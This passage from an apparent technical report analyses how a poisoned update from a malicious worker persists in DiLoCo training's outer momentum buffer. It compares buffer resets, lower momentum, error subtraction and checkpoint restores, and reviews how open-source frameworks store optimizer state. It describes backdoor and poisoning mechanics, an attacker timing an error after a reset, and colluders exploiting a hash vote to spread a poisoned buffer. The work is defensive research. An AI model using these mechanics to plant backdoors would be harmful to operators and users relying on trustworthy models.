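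Frequent resets slow progress along directions that are already slow. With D = 0.05 and a reset every three rounds, 40 per cent of the distance remains after nine rounds, compared with 2 per cent without resets. When D is close to zero, the estimate of 8.1 rounds is nearly right for a single reset. The evidence that resets do little harm overall comes from experiments on one small model, and a longer run might depend more on slow directions.

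The flat curves are also weaker evidence than they look. A run of 12,500 inner steps has only about 24 rounds at H = 512 and six at H = 2,048, so a reset scheduled every 7, 9 or 11 rounds never happens at H = 2,048. The flat curves also all use μ = 0.7, while the curves without resets use values up to 0.9. The heat maps give a fairer comparison because they cover the same grid of settings with and without resets.

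It is also unclear which form of buffer the experiments used. The paper's theory uses an averaging buffer, which gives each new pseudo-gradient a weight of 1−μ. The tuned setting has an effective outer rate of 0.9 if the experiments also used this buffer, or 3 if they used DiLoCo's usual one. Both are well below the original recipe's rate of 7.

Topollai and colleagues did not test an attack, but the effect of resets on one can be calculated. At η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9, resetting the buffer after every third round limits a single error's push to 2.4e if the error arrives in the first round after a reset, 1.9e in the second and 1.3e in the third. An attacker who knows the schedule would choose the first round, but even then the resets cut the push by about two thirds, and nobody has to detect the attack.

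They also tried soft restarts, which keep a fraction of the old buffer and mix in the current pseudo-gradient. These brought small improvements at best, and their two extra settings were sensitive to round length. Soft restarts also have a security drawback, because they keep the same fraction of the poison.

A single reset after an incident raises less concern about stability. Sharma and colleagues' stability criterion applies from any starting weights and buffer, so in their linear model, emptying the buffer once can't make a stable run unstable.

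### The price of lower momentum

An operator could instead use less momentum from the start. Kallusky and colleagues provide the best evidence on what would be lost, although they measured the compute savings with a single worker.

On open-source models of 125 million to 1 billion parameters, AdamW alone needed 1.4 to 1.69 times as much compute to match AdamW with the outer Nesterov step. In one run with 300 million parameters, AdamW with the outer step reached the final validation loss of AdamW alone in 78 per cent of the steps. In a production setting with much larger models, the advantage varied by benchmark, from 1.2 to 2 times for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token) and from 1.35 to 2.75 times for dense ones. All these factors come from curves fitted to a limited number of runs, and for the open-source models the team warns that such fits can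 be unreliable.

Some of this gain would remain without momentum, because the outer step has other effects. With μ = 0, the method becomes Lookahead, an older optimizer that moves a slow copy of the weights towards a fast one. The full method beat Lookahead in a test on a 120-million-parameter model, so momentum contributes to the gain. Sarfi and colleagues tested the effect of removing outer momentum completely more directly, in runs with several workers, and the loss was about 0.11 higher without it.

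The open-source search found a gain of 1.4 to 1.69 times with μ no higher than 0.75, so a gain of that size doesn't require μ = 0.9. At η = 0.8 and μ = 0.75, an error moves the weights less than half as far in total as it does at the original DiLoCo settings.

A separate test on a 210-million-parameter model compared μ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with between 1 and 400 inner steps per round. The best result came from μ = 0.9, but only with a suitable round length. The best length was 20 inner steps, and anything from 5 to 100 worked nearly as well. Performance at μ = 0.5 depended much less on round length and was consistently worse. DiLoCo originally used 500 inner steps, which is outside the tested range, so the penalty for a lower μ in rounds that long is uncertain. Topollai and colleagues found that the best momentum fell as rounds got longer, which suggests that the penalty may be smaller in long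 rounds.

### Subtracting a known error

If the operator knows e, a repair can remove the error and leave the honest content of the buffer alone. At a constant outer rate, d rounds after the poisoned one, it has three steps:

1. Recompute the poisoned round's combined pseudo-gradient without the malicious worker. The difference from the original is e.
2. Subtract μ^d e from the buffer.
3. Add η(1−μ^(d+2))/(1−μ) times e to the weights, which reverses the steps already taken.

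The first step needs a record of what the workers sent. With plain averaging, the combined vector and the malicious worker's vector are enough. A median or trimmed mean requires every worker's vector, because removing one input can change which values the filter selects. For a 1-billion-parameter model at 32 bits per number, eight workers produce 32 gigabytes per round. Keeping the last ten rounds takes 320 gigabytes, and keeping all 128 rounds takes about 4 terabytes.

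The repair is exact if the operator finishes it before the next round begins. Once that round starts, honest workers train from the displaced weights, and their corrections also enter the weights and the buffer. The formula doesn't account for those corrections.

At η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9, the formula in step 3 gives a correction of 3.28e four rounds after the poisoned one (d = 4). This is the right amount for a backdoor that honest training does not affect (D = 0). In a direction with D = 0.05, the actual displacement is 2.51e, so the repair overshoots by 0.77e. In a direction with D = 1, honest workers have already removed almost all of the error, and the repair creates a new displacement of 3.3e, larger than the original 1.33e. Subtraction therefore works best for a backdoor that honest training leaves in place, and it can do serious harm after general damage.

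Research on recovery in federated learning addresses the same difficulty by replaying training instead of subtracting. *FedRecover* (2022) has the server store the global model and every client's update in each round. After detection, the server retraces the run without the malicious clients and uses the stored history to estimate what the remaining clients would have sent. This requires far less work from the clients than retraining from scratch. The paper tests the method on four datasets, against both general attacks and backdoors.

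*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes a similar scheme with more checks. The server estimates most updates itself with L-BFGS, a method that infers curvature from past changes in the weights and gradients. It requests exact updates from clients at regular intervals and in the final rounds, so that estimation errors don't build up. A DiLoCo version would have to rebuild the momentum buffer along with the weights. Its estimates might also be less accurate, because one DiLoCo pseudo-gradient covers hundreds of AdamW steps.

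### Returning to a checkpoint

Restoring both the weights and the momentum buffer from a checkpoint saved before the poisoned round removes the whole error, including any updates honest workers made in response to it. The run then repeats d+1 rounds, plus any rounds between the checkpoint and the attack.

If the operator restores only the weights, the poison stays in the buffer and pushes the clean weights again. Even if the operator detects the poison immediately, the buffer applies 81 per cent of the poison's original total push. Restoring only the weights helps least when detection is fastest, because the poison in the buffer has had the least time to decay.

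The next table compares the options five rounds after the attack, at η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9, for an error that honest training doesn't correct. The comparison holds if the honest pseudo-gradients are constant and a state was saved just before the poisoned round.

| Action | Total push from the error | Honest rounds lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7e | 0 |
| Clear the buffer | 3.7e | 8.1 |
| Set μ to 0.5 for three rounds | 4.3e | 7.7 |
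| Subtract the error from the buffer only | 3.7e | 0 |
| Subtract it from buffer and weights | 0 | 0 |
| Restore the weights, keep the buffer | 3.3e | 6 |
| Restore the weights, clear the buffer | 0 | 14.1 |
| Restore both | 0 | 6 |

By this estimate, restoring both the weights and the buffer sets training back less than clearing the buffer if detection takes no more than seven rounds, and it removes all effects of the poisoned round. A reset probably sets training back by fewer than 8.1 rounds, so the cutoff may be earlier than seven. A run that saves its weights but not its buffer can't avoid the setback of a reset, because returning safely to the saved weights also requires clearing the buffer.

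An operator must also decide how far to roll back the model. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) estimates how strongly the malicious clients influenced each stored model and chooses the latest one where that influence is below a set threshold. It then uses calibrated versions of the stored updates to speed up retraining. This saves work if early influence was slight, but a threshold on overall influence could miss a small push towards a backdoor. Rolling back to before the malicious worker joined is safer but may require much more retraining.

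### What open-source implementations store and share

Most public software protects the outer optimizer's state against crashes, which also preserves a poisoned buffer. According to a description reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a node that joins a run in Prime Intellect's training framework downloads the latest model and optimizer state from its peers, then sends a pseudo-gradient of zero in its first round so that the others needn't wait for it. The new node therefore starts with any error in the optimizer state it downloaded. Huang, Rice and Huang demonstrated a similar transfer in PyTorch's software, where a new group of machines copied its state from a running one.

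A worker that misses the poisoned round isn't protected from it either. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a worker that stalls receives all the updates it missed when it resumes.

Software that keeps participants' copies identical can undo a repair. *Prime Collective Communications Library* (Keiblinger, Sieg and colleagues, 2025) describes a coordinating process that compares a hash, or short fingerprint, of each participant's parameters and optimizer state. According to Prime Intellect's *Master Orchestration*, participants that don't have the most common version download it. If one participant clears its buffer alone, the library puts the poisoned buffer back, so all participants have to clear their buffers in the same round. Colluding participants could also exploit this vote, because if their version is the most common, the library gives everyone their buffer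 without any pseudo-gradient filter examining it.

A reset should write zeros into the existing momentum buffer, because Prime Intellect's *Common Footguns* warns developers against replacing arrays in memory instead of overwriting them. It also warns against leaving momentum buffers out of the shared state. The DiLoCo pseudo-code by Keiblinger and colleagues is therefore risky to copy, since, judging by its variable names, the shared list includes the inner optimizer's state but not the outer optimizer's. To return to an older checkpoint, the operator has to restart the coordinator first, because it accepts only the next version number.

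PyTorch's fault-tolerant DiLoCo keeps a backup of the weights. If an error occurs during the DiLoCo step, the software discards that step and returns the parameters to the last synchronization, according to PyTorch's *LocalSGD* page. The page describes no equivalent for the outer momentum buffer. A poisoned pseudo-gradient also causes no software error, so it wouldn't trigger this rollback.

Forgather's *DiLoCo Architecture & Maintainer Guide* describes a design better suited to recovery. One server holds the weights and the outer optimizer, with defaults of η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. When automatic saving is on, the server writes both to one file per saved round, so the operator can load weights and matching optimizer state from before the attack. The files don't include individual workers' pseudo-gradients, so the operator can't use them to subtract a poisoned contribution exactly.

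Even there, restoring the server alone may not be enough. If a worker's submission fails because the server is restarting, the worker reconnects, downloads the restored weights and recomputes its pseudo-gradient against them. But the worker's own weights still derive from the poisoned version, so the new pseudo-gradient would include the difference between the clean and poisoned weights. If every worker did this, the outer optimizer would move the model back towards the poisoned weights. If honest updates didn't correct that displacement, momentum could eventually enlarge it sevenfold. The operator can prevent this by restarting the workers too, because each worker copies the server's weights into its own model at startup.
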